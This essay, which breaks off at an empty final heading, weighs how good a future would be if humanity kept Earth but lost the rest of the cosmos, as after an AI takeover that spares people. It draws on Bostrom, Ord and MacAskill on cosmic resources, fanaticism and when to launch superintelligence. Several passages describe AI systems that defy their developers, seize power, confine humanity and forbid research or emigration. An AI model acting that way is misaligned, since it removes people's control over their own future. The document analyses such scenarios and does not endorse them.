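# The value of a future in which humanity keeps Earth but loses the rest of the cosmos

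## What humanity would keep and what it would lose

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Almost all of it lies outside the solar system. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) describes a "great common endowment" that runs down while nobody uses it. In a confined future, humanity survives and keeps Earth or the solar system but controls nothing beyond that. How good would such a future be compared with the best one humanity could reach?

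The question has become pressing because of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every kind of thinking. Such AI might let humanity settle other star systems within decades, or it might settle them for itself. In an AI takeover, AI systems that defy their developers' intentions gain effectively all power. This could lead to disempowerment, in which humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but can no longer decide what happens to the world at large. Some moral views rank that outcome close to the best one available and others barely above extinction, largely because they disagree about how much the size of a future matters to its value.

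### The size of the endowment

The expansion of space limits how much of the cosmos humanity could ever reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates this limit from the standard cosmological model, in which distant galaxies recede from Earth ever faster. A light signal that leaves Earth today will eventually reach only the galaxies that now lie within 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. It holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

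A star's value to a civilization depends on how the civilization uses it. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom roughly estimated that 10¹⁰ (ten billion) biological humans might live around an average star. Alternatively, by his estimate, a planet-sized computer powered by the star might perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer, so the computer could run 10²⁵ simulated minds at once, if simulated minds are possible.

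Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this figure to estimate what an AI would give up by leaving Earth its daylight. A humanity confined to Earth would also have limited time. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in estimating that Earth has at least another billion years before the Sun makes it too hot for life. The Sun should keep shining for about five billion years.

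| Quantity | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth | 4.5 parts in 10 billion | MIRI |
| Galaxies in the affectable universe | about 20 billion | Ord |
| Stars in the affectable universe | about 10²² | Ord |
| Biological humans for each star | 10¹⁰ | Bostrom (2003) |
| Operations per second for each star | 10⁴² | Bostrom (2003) |
| Operations per second for each brain | 10¹⁷ | Bostrom (2003) |
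| Time for which Earth stays habitable | at least 1 billion years | Bostrom (2013) |

These numbers are uncertain. *A Map of the Universe* (Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues, 2005) puts the number of stars that Earth's radio signals will ever pass at about 2 × 10²¹, near the bottom of Ord's range. Travel speed matters more, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed. Ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter. If the expansion of space does not keep accelerating, Ord's limits may not hold at all. But even a factor of a thousand barely affects the comparison between a confined future and the alternative, because the gap between them is much larger.

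### The range of confined futures

Ord also estimates the power that a civilization could draw on at each scale: 2 × 10¹⁷ watts for a planet like Earth, 4 × 10²⁶ for the Sun, 4 × 10³⁷ for the Milky Way and 4 × 10⁴⁶ for the affectable universe. By that measure a humanity with Earth alone holds about 5 parts in 10³⁰ of the whole. With the solar system it holds one part in 10²⁰. A more generous settlement might leave it the Milky Way, which comes to about one part in a billion. (Counting galaxies gives one part in 20 billion, but the Milky Way is a good deal brighter than the average galaxy.)

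So "confined" can describe futures with enormously different resources. Keeping the whole solar system instead of only Earth would multiply the available power by about two billion. It would also remove the billion-year deadline, since people who can build habitats in space don't need Earth's surface to stay cool. Keeping the Milky Way would multiply the power by another hundred billion and add small red stars that will burn for trillions of years.

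Even if humanity kept only Earth, it would keep a future that is large by present standards. Bostrom calculates that a billion people at a time, living on Earth for a billion years, would make 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, more than a million for each person now alive. At the computing rates he uses, Earth's share of sunlight could power about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ simulated minds, though that would leave no light for plants.

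It also matters whether the confinement ends. A delay would lose humanity little if the galaxies were still unclaimed afterwards. Ord finds that the affectable universe loses only about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, or roughly three galaxies. Waiting a million years, which is longer than humanity has existed, would forfeit about 0.02% of the galaxies. Waiting 100 million years would forfeit about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. It would take some 150 billion years for expansion to cut humanity off from everything except the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that gravity holds together with the Milky Way.

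That holds only if nobody else takes the rest of the cosmos in the meantime. In *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) suggests that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, which could let the first wave of settlers keep nearly everything permanently. If an AI has sent out that first wave, humanity's confinement may well be permanent, even if humans hoped it would be temporary.

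The loss also depends on whether people chose it. People who choose to stay on Earth, perhaps because they think the rest of the cosmos should remain a nature preserve, can usually change their minds. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the long-run prospects of humanity under AI, describes a future in which the restriction is imposed. In its scenario, AIs that care slightly about human welfare leave humanity a tiny share of the cosmos's resources and put no limit on the quality of life that people can achieve with it. But people lose room to grow. A fixed amount of matter supports a fixed amount of computation, so no human mind could develop to the level of the AIs in charge. In the very distant future, when usable energy runs short everywhere, a small holding would force shorter lives or smaller populations long before a large one would. Neither limit would be noticeable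 within an ordinary human lifespan.

### A scale for comparing futures

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the value of futures with gambles. Extinction, meaning that no humans remain and no morally valuable successors replace them, has the value 0. The best feasible future has the value 1. This is the future humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Any other future *F* is worth *p* if a guarantee of *F* is exactly as good as a gamble with chance *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. The arithmetic is then simple:

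v(*F*) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Suppose someone compares a guaranteed, comfortable future on Earth with a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. The gamble seems better to them if the chance of the best feasible future is 50%, and worse if it is 10%. At 20%, neither option seems better than the other. For this person, the comfortable future is worth 0.2 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. Their judgment implies that a 25% chance of the best feasible future is better than the guaranteed comfortable one, even though that gamble carries a 75% chance of extinction. Anyone who finds this conclusion hard to accept has a reason to raise the 0.2.

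The method works only for moral views that can compare any two prospects and whose comparisons fit the standard axioms of expected utility theory. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some reasonable views don't meet these conditions. The scale also ranks outcomes without settling what anyone may do, so someone can think the gamble is better and still think it very wrong to take it on behalf of everyone else. The scale goes below zero for futures worse than extinction.

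A future can be good and still have a low score, because a score of 1 may be extremely far above it. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the world's total wealth at $400 trillion. A person with a billionth of that would have $400,000 and would not be destitute. They also point out that in the 1920s cosmologists began to realize that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. If value grows in proportion to resources, that discovery cut the score of every future confined to Earth by the same factor, without making life in those futures any worse.

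### Common-sense utopia

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "common-sense utopia" as a fixed example of a good but modest future. In it, about a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it if they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose from many cultures and communities. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, Earth is an unspoiled natural paradise, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this future as confined to the solar system when they score it.

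Common-sense utopia is an optimistic example, and it fits a confinement that people chose much better than one an AI imposed, because its inhabitants are free and govern themselves. An AI in control might limit the population, forbid research that could threaten it (especially research into new AI) or stop people from leaving, while still keeping everyone healthy, rich and cheerful. Anyone who thinks freedom and self-government are a large part of a good life should rate such a future lower than common-sense utopia, perhaps much lower, even before considering size.

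The main moral views disagree about how much the size of a future matters. On the total view, an outcome is as good as the sum of the wellbeing in it, so a future with a tiny share of the resources can hold only a tiny share of the value. On person-affecting views, an outcome's value depends on how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway, not on how many people anyone creates. On satiable views, also called bounded views, added resources or lives add less and less value, up to a ceiling that a modest civilization might already approach. To illustrate how moral uncertainty works, MacAskill and Moorhouse assign common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 on a view without a ceiling and 0.8 on two views with one. The 0.0001 is only a stand-in for "very small", since a value strictly proportional to the share of starlight would be nearer to 10⁻²⁰.

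### Why a comfortable future can count as an existential catastrophe

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to cause the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or to destroy, permanently and drastically, its potential to develop in desirable ways. He sorts existential catastrophes into four classes, and a permanently confined future could fall into either of two. It would count as permanent stagnation if people never reached mature technology, because they renounced it or an AI withheld it. If they had mature technology but only a small part of the cosmos to use it on, it would be what Bostrom calls flawed realization. The flaw has to be irremediable, meaning that nobody can feasibly fix it later, and "dismal", meaning that humanity realizes only a small fraction of the value it could otherwise have realized. A world in which everyone lives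 well can be dismal in this sense.

Common-sense utopia doesn't fit Bostrom's account of existential risk perfectly. He also requires the severity to be at least "crushing", which he explains as death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, and nobody in common-sense utopia suffers either. The case for calling it a catastrophe depends entirely on the lost potential, and so on a judgement about how much value the lost galaxies would have held. Bostrom acknowledges that classifying a future as a flawed realization takes a value judgement, and someone who gives common-sense utopia 0.8 has no reason to call it dismal.

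A second complication is that Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which presumably includes an AI built here. If such an AI filled the galaxies with conscious beings whose lives were worth living, Earth-originating life would have realized much of its potential, and only biological humans would be confined to Earth. Bostrom's example of a flawed realization, by contrast, is a future in which machines that are not conscious replace humans.

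An existential catastrophe is not bad by definition either. Bostrom allows that one could be a benefit if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds that the notion is not completely clear and examines, among other choices, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. The choice matters here because if humanity's chance of ever controlling the galaxies was already slim, an event that confines it to Earth for good destroys a vast potential but rather less expected value.

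Whether a future counts as an existential catastrophe matters in practice because Bostrom's rule of thumb, which he calls maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids one. Applied literally, the rule gives no reason to prefer common-sense utopia to extinction if both count as existential catastrophes. Bostrom offers it only as an aid to setting priorities. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues against any simple split between existential catastrophes and all other futures. For futures confined to Earth, that objection seems right even if one accepts Bostrom's definition, since a world of a hundred billion happy people is far better than a world with nobody in it, even if both are classed as existential catastrophes.

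## The total view, on which almost all value is lost

On the total view, common-sense utopia is far better than extinction, but it falls almost as far short of the best feasible future as extinction does. This view adds up wellbeing, so ten times as many equally happy lives are ten times as good, however many lives there are already. People who hold this view can agree that a future confined to Earth would be wonderful for everyone living in it, but they regret that a far larger number of people would never live.

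### Lives lost for each second of delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates how quickly potential lives are lost while the stars go unused. He counts only the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and holds, by his rough figure, 10¹³ stars. That is about a billionth of the stars in the affectable universe. He notes that the larger the region, the less certain it is that no other civilization will have settled parts of it first. If each star supported 10²⁵ simulated minds, the supercluster could hold 10³⁸ at a time. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer per second.

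Bostrom sets aside a much higher estimate by Milan Ćirković, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, because it assumes that a civilization could use all the energy now going to waste. He also gives a more cautious figure that leaves out simulated minds. If each star supported 10¹⁰ biological people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would still mean the loss of more than 10¹³ lives. At that rate, about five minutes of delay would lose as many lives as Earth could support in a billion years (10¹⁶).

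Bostrom argues that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of settling space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could bring settlement forward or push it back by decades at most. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of the total value. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point raises the chance of settlement by the same amount and gains 1% of the total, so it is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Ord's later figures strengthen the case for patience, since the affectable universe takes about 50 million years to lose 1% of its volume.

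On the total view, permanent confinement to Earth is nearly as bad as extinction because it loses almost all the value the future could hold, whereas a delay of a few centuries loses only a tiny fraction of it. Bostrom advises utilitarians to minimize existential risk, which by his definition can include confinement as well as extinction.

### How far the argument reaches beyond utilitarians

Someone may think that relationships, character, self-expression and beauty make a life good, as well as pleasure. As Bostrom points out, this view changes what makes each life good without changing how lives add up. His argument requires only that one person's welfare not count for less because many other people are also happy or because it comes later.

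He then relaxes both assumptions. He says it is enough for one significant component of the good to add up across people, even if other components don't. For example, suppose that value is the sum of diversity and total wellbeing, that the two count equally in an ideal solar system, and that diversity can hardly rise any further. With 10²² times the resources, wellbeing grows 10²²-fold while diversity barely changes. The solar system then has about 2 × 10⁻²² of the achievable value instead of 10⁻²², so almost all value is still lost.

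Bostrom also says that the conclusion would hold even with some discounting of later benefits. This seems right only for very low rates. At 1% a year, a benefit 10,000 years from now counts for less than 10⁻⁴³ times as much as the same benefit today, and light takes about ten times that long to cross the Milky Way. Someone discounting at that rate could still care about the thousands of stars within a hundred light years, but other galaxies would count for practically nothing.

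### The scores of a galaxy, a solar system and a planet

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a more general argument in *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the *Better Futures* essays. It covers all linear views, those on which the greatest achievable value grows in proportion to the available resources. The total view is the best-known example. They argue that at large scales linear views, and only linear views, are separable, meaning that one can divide the cosmos into regions, value each region by itself and add up the results.

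Separability concerns what is valuable in itself, so it is consistent with most familiar goods having diminishing value. A second hospital in a town is worth less than the first, but a hospital is valuable for what it does for people. The value of a happy community in one galaxy doesn't seem to depend on how many such communities exist in another galaxy that its members will never see. Practical gains from size, such as specialization and trade, could make two galaxies together worth more than twice as much as one, but MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that these gains even out at large enough scales.

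Separability makes it easy to score a confined future. Let *f* be the share of the resources that humanity keeps, *q* how well humanity uses its share compared with the best possible use, and *r* how well anyone else uses the rest. Then:

v(*F*) = *f* × *q* + (1 − *f*) × *r*

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this reasoning to an ideal society that fills the Milky Way. It has one galaxy out of 20 billion, so it achieves one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. They explicitly assume that nobody would otherwise use the remaining galaxies for extremely good ends, which makes *r* zero in the formula. If *r* were even slightly above zero, the value of those galaxies would far exceed the value of everything humanity did with its own share. The low scores therefore depend on what an AI or anyone else would do with the rest of the cosmos.

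The same method gives scores for smaller parts of the cosmos. The Sun is one of about 10²² stars, so an ideal solar system scores 10⁻²². Earth receives 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so an ideal Earth using only the sunlight it receives scores about 5 × 10⁻³². Ord's estimates of available power can be used to check these scores.

| What humanity keeps | Score from counting galaxies or stars | Score from available power |
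|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Solar system | 10⁻²² | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Earth's sunlight | 5 × 10⁻³² | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |

The two methods' estimates for the solar system and Earth differ by a factor of 100, partly because the Sun is brighter than most stars and partly because the number of stars is so uncertain. Both methods overestimate Earth's value because they ignore that it will stay habitable for only about a billion years. Under either method, a future confined to Earth or the solar system still loses almost all value. By the first method, replacing certain extinction with an ideal future in the solar system is worth as much as a 1 in 10²² chance of the best feasible future.

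### Why keeping the galaxies would not be enough

On a linear view, a future that loses the galaxies is sure to score near zero as long as *r* is zero. A future that keeps them could still score low, because *q* matters as much as *f*. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that *q* would probably be low unless people deliberately steered the future toward the best use of resources.

Their argument starts from separability, the assumption that the value of each region doesn't depend on what happens in the others. If that holds, some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best possible future consists of as many copies of it as the cosmos can hold. They suggest that this arrangement could be anything from a planet with an age-long history to a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. A civilization could use the same matter in an astronomical number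 of other ways. If the value of the possible uses has a fat-tailed distribution, as wealth does, a few are worth vastly more than all the others, and a civilization that chose among them for reasons other than their value would almost certainly miss those few.

On Bostrom's figures, the affectable universe could hold about 10³² biological humans at a time, or about 10⁴⁷ simulated minds. If simulated minds are possible and their lives are as good as human ones, a universe full of biological humans would have only 10⁻¹⁵ of the value of one full of simulated minds, even though humanity would have lost no territory. The Milky Way alone, full of simulated minds, would be worth about 50,000 times as much as the universe of biological humans.

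There is little direct evidence for fat tails. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to the distributions of city sizes and scientific citations, and to people who describe a few experiences as worth more than years of ordinary life. Bertrand Russell, for instance, wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect he was exaggerating. They also cite a 2023 survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Such ratings are weak evidence of how much value a future civilization could get from a given amount of energy.

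Their point about uncertainty is stronger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the best use of resources is a million times as valuable as a typical use, and a 90% chance that it is no better. In expectation, the best use is then worth about 100,000 times as much as the typical one. But there is still a 90% chance that a typical use is about as good as any other, so a person with these beliefs shouldn't be confident that an ordinary future would be poor.

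If humanity would have used the galaxies badly, the loss is smaller than the scores indicate, but almost all value is still lost. Even at a millionth of the best possible efficiency, the whole affectable universe would be worth 10¹⁶ times as much as an ideal solar system.

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise one possibility that could help a confined future much more. A classical utilitarian might care most about the chance of producing an infinite amount of value. A civilization with that aim would try the most promising approaches first, so its first star system might contribute far more than its billionth. Value would then stop growing in proportion to resources, and a civilization with few resources might achieve a good part of what one with many could. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave this idea for further work and note that the future would still have to serve a very specific and unusual goal.

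### A 0.001% chance of the best future

MacAskill and Moorhouse test linear views with a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. Because common-sense utopia stays within the solar system, its score can't be higher than about 10⁻²². On a linear view, the gamble is therefore around 10¹⁷ times as good. Philosophers call this kind of judgement fanatical, and many people take it as a sign that something is wrong with the theory behind it.

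*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that avoiding such judgements is harder than it looks. In its story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks good, because it multiplies the payoff by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

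Beckstead and Thomas generalize the story into a three-way choice for any theory of how good gambles are:

- On a *reckless* theory, an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough payoff is better than any sure thing.
- On a *timid* theory, there comes a point where no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- On a *non-transitive* theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

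The total view leads to reckless choices when its holders rank gambles by expected value, because there is no limit to how much value additional good lives can add.

This paradox is milder in the real cosmos, whose size limits the number of trades. Starting from one solar system, 22 tenfold increases reach the whole affectable universe. If each trade cuts the chance of success by 0.1%, a 98% chance remains, and accepting a 2% risk of extinction to gain 20 billion galaxies doesn't look fanatical. Each trade would have to cut the chance by about 40% for it to fall to about 0.001%. The first trade would then swap a guaranteed solar system for a 60% chance of ten solar systems and a 40% chance of extinction. A person could refuse that without seeming timid. So the devil's trades make a good case for running small risks for the sake of the cosmos, but a much weaker one for the 0.001% gamble.

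### The price of avoiding fanaticism

Defenders of the total view can also cite Beckstead and Thomas, who argue that on a timid theory the ranking of two options can depend on distant galaxies that neither option affects. In their example, one option would create a trillion times as many lives as another, with a trillion times the probability, yet it fails to be better because of lives that may exist in an unreachable galaxy. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, updates an old objection by Derek Parfit and similarly argues that people who reject fanaticism may need to know how life went in ancient Egypt before they can tell which of today's options is better. Anyone who found separability plausible for galaxies will find this hard to accept.

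Wilkinson also argues that opponents of fanaticism face a problem when payoffs are scaled up. If one gamble is better than another, it seems natural that it should stay better when every payoff in both grows by the same factor. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, someone who accepts this principle but rejects fanaticism must at some point prefer a minuscule payoff to an astronomically large one because the minuscule one is very slightly more probable.

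People's dislike of the gamble may also be unreliable. Wilkinson cites studies in which people handled small probabilities badly. In one, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Someone who rounds 0.001% down to zero will see the gamble as certain extinction and reject it for a bad reason. But the studies don't show that people who get the probability right would accept the gamble, which still carries a 99.999% chance of extinction.

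Ignoring all probabilities below some cutoff doesn't easily avoid the problem either. Kokotajlo (2018) argues in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a view that undermines the case for mainstream projects to improve the long-term future without also undermining the case for voting or wearing a seatbelt. The chance that a seatbelt will save someone's life on a particular drive is far below 0.001%.

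Beckstead and Thomas find all three options unpalatable, including recklessness. They show that a reckless person will also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff. In one of their examples, people in the far future have the resources to build an extremely good utopia. They are nearly sure that infinite value is impossible, but they keep devoting nearly all their resources to research into it because they never become completely certain that the research will fail.

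The comparison between Earth and the affectable universe involves only finite amounts, so the total view gives a confined future a low score however the puzzles about infinity are resolved. But the reasons for thinking that value grows in proportion to resources still apply beyond 20 billion galaxies, so a view that was linear only up to that size would look arbitrary.

### Which gamble is better and which gamble anyone may take

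MacAskill and Moorhouse note that linear views rank prospects but don't settle which gambles anyone may take. The 0.001% gamble would almost certainly kill everyone alive, and most of them would never have agreed to it, so a person can rate it the better prospect and still refuse it. Beckstead and Thomas likewise don't claim that people should always choose the best prospect, though they think this is often true.

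The distinction answers only part of the objection. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it seems wrong to rate a small chance of a grand future so highly, even if nobody acts on the rating. Suppose a natural process will settle humanity's fate and nobody can affect it. People who hold a linear view should still hope for a process that almost certainly leads to extinction but has a small chance of producing a grand future, rather than one that guarantees common-sense utopia. Classical utilitarians can't use the distinction at all, because they think the right act is the one with the best expected consequences.

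## The person-affecting view, on which most of what matters could be saved

A future confined to Earth scores close to zero on the total view because so many people would never live. On the person-affecting view, their absence is not a loss, because one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who never exists cannot be worse off. An empty galaxy is therefore not bad in itself, and neither is one run by aliens or an AI. Even if such a galaxy were full of happy beings, their happiness wouldn't make up for harm to people on Earth.

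The galaxies can still matter as resources that people who count might have used. About 8 billion people are alive today, and how good a future confined to Earth is for them depends on how much each would gain from a share of the cosmos, compared with a share of Earth.

### Who counts

On the strictest version of the view, only people alive now count. A wider version also counts people who will exist whatever anyone does. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* gives a reason to think the wider version adds few people. Which child a couple has depends on which sperm fertilizes which egg, so anything that changes when people meet or conceive also changes who is born. An event as large as an AI takeover would change this almost everywhere. If it happened in 2040, the wider version would count children conceived before then, but hardly anyone from later generations.

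Many defenders of person-affecting views make an exception for bad lives. They hold that creating a miserable person is bad, although creating a happy one is not good. On this view, an AI that filled the galaxies with suffering would make the outcome worse, but one that left them empty would not.

### Forty years of life or a share of the cosmos

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom asks how much a person-affecting utilitarian should worry about extinction. If nobody now alive will survive long enough to use much of the cosmos, each person would lose about 40 years of life on average, or 240 billion years in total for the six billion people then alive. Bostrom considers this a disaster of roughly the same size as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but wouldn't override every other goal. On the same assumption, everyone now alive would die before anyone settled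 the galaxies, so they would lose nothing from confinement, and a comfortable Earth would score about 1.

But Bostrom thinks this assumption is too confident. Superintelligence or a medical breakthrough could stop people from aging within a few decades, and he thinks technological forecasts have too poor a record for anyone to put the chance below, say, 1%. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so a 1% chance is enough to matter. If living people have that chance of reaching the galaxies and would benefit enormously from them, a future that good would include those benefits.

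Bostrom sees reasons both for and against thinking that present people would benefit enormously from settling space. Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money, but future technology might turn resources into welfare in new ways, by enlarging people's minds and greatly extending their subjective lifespans. Bostrom doubts that the value of these gains must fall off sharply. If it doesn't, present people would gain an astronomical amount in expectation from settling space, even if they probably won't live to see it.

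### What one person could do with a star

On Bostrom's figures, a star could power about 10²⁵ simulated minds. If 8 billion people shared one star equally, each would have about 10¹⁵ times the computing power of a human brain. The sunlight that reaches Earth would give each person about 560,000 times a brain's computing power, and the whole affectable universe would give each about 10³⁷ times.

Someone whose mind ran on a computer could use the extra power to think faster. If minds can run that fast, 560,000 brain-equivalents used entirely for speed would provide 560,000 years of experience in each calendar year. A person might instead build a larger mind that could understand and enjoy things no human can. More resources could also keep that person alive long after the Sun has burned out. If every addition is worth as much as the one before, a confined future gets almost the same tiny score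 on the person-affecting view as on the total view.

There are good reasons to expect diminishing returns. A mind spread across the Milky Way would take about 100,000 years to send a signal from one side to the other, so it could hardly function as a single mind. To use distant galaxies where they are, people would have to send copies of themselves, and it is doubtful that a copy's happy life benefits the original. After trillions of years, people might also share so little memory or character with their earlier selves that further years would hardly benefit those earlier selves.

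The score depends heavily on how fast the returns diminish. In the logarithmic case below, a life with one brain-equivalent is worth one unit, and each tenfold increase in computing power adds another unit. In the last case, a life with *n* brain-equivalents is worth *n*/(*n* + 1,000), which levels off at 1. All the scores assume that 8 billion people share the resources equally, and ignore differences in how long the resources last.

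| How a person's welfare grows | Score with Earth's sunlight | Score with the solar system |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to computing power | 5 × 10⁻³² | 10⁻²² |
| By one unit for each tenfold increase | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Toward a ceiling | 0.998 | almost 1 |

No one has evidence about human welfare at anything like these scales. Most of what people want today, such as health, freedom, knowledge and time with those they love, takes far less than 560,000 brain-equivalents, so a ceiling, or something close to one, seems more likely than proportional growth. But if someone who ranks prospects by expected value is 99% sure that welfare levels off and gives proportional growth a 1% chance, that 1% still contributes about 10³⁵ times the value of a life with one brain-equivalent. This far outweighs everything else in the calculation, so the problem of fanaticism arises again within a single life.

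Some people think a simulated mind wouldn't be conscious, or wouldn't be the same person as the human it replaced. On either view, the case for a high score is much stronger, because a biological human can use only a limited amount of energy. Earth receives about 22 million watts of sunlight for each person now alive, roughly 10,000 times the average person's energy use today.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

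In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the person-affecting view, considering only the interests of existing people, and asks when people should launch superintelligent AI. He compares launching it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since aging and disease will kill everyone now alive if nothing changes. He sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, including aliens, infinite value and the moral status of digital minds.

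His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

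(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%. The result depends on a very large gain in lifespan. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, with no gain in quality, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. Waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe, but people keep dying in the meantime. The table gives the best delay if research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

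| Assumption added | Best delay at 20% initial risk | Best delay at 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less, at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life is twice as good after the launch | none | 6.7 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The last row uses a concave utility function, on which each added year is worth less than the one before. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. He defines utility as

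*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where *x* is a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years of life. His main value for γ, 0.26, comes from research in health economics. It makes utility grow as the 0.74th power of *x*. People with this function would refuse the coin flip for a doubled lifespan, but they would accept it if heads multiplied their remaining years by 2.6.

Value diminishes only mildly here. If the same function applied to shares of computing power, Earth's sunlight would score about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, which is practically nothing. The health research concerns ordinary human lifespans, so it doesn't establish what a person could gain from a galaxy. But it does show that a confined future doesn't score highly just because extra years are worth less and less. The returns have to diminish much faster than they do in Bostrom's model.

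Bostrom describes a "full cup" stance, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. Earth could easily provide 70 good years, so on this stance it would offer nearly everything a long life can. Bostrom rejects the stance because it probably reflects the illness and loneliness that often come with old age today. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

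In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a capable system to study. The best plan is then often to build such a system quickly and pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it. The best launch date for people who are old, sick or poor is generally earlier than for others, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the delay. He stresses that the models don't by themselves support any policy.

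These models concern the timing of AI, but they also bear on confined futures, because the galaxies play no part in them. All the gains come from longer and better lives, and 8 billion people could live for 1,400 years without leaving Earth. If those are the gains that matter, a confined future could provide nearly all of them.

### A takeover that spares people

In his models, Bostrom defines risk as the probability that AI causes human extinction, or more generally as the share of the population expected to die when superintelligence arrives. He doesn't separately model a takeover in which an AI spares people but keeps control. He only remarks that the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence might be as high as 100%, because such an AI might not kill everyone.

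His simplest model is easy to extend. Let *d* be the share of people who die in a takeover and *L* the average number of years left to the survivors. Even if a takeover were certain, launching would raise average life expectancy when:

(1 − *d*) × *L* > 40

Survivors would need more than 80 years each if half of humanity died, and more than 40 if nobody did. So Bostrom's remark holds only if the AI spares people and also gives them much longer lives, or at least lets them develop life-extending medicine themselves.

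On a scale built from the same numbers, immediate extinction scores 0 and a launch that gives everyone 1,400 years scores 1. A takeover that spares everyone also scores 1 if the AI shares its medicine, but only 40/1,400, or about 0.03, if people are left with today's lifespans. By this measure, access to medicine matters far more to a confined humanity than access to other stars.

These scores leave out freedom and self-government, which many people would count as part of a good life. They also leave out fates worse than death, which would score below zero on a person-affecting view. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gave the example of powerful people using AI to hold everyone else in permanent servitude.

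Another commenter pointed out that perhaps only billionaires would get the longer lives. If 3,000 people lived for 1,400 years and everyone else for 40, the average lifespan would exceed 40 years by less than five hours. The high scores would therefore apply only if an AI that kept humanity on Earth treated people fairly evenly.

### The dispute over Bostrom's models

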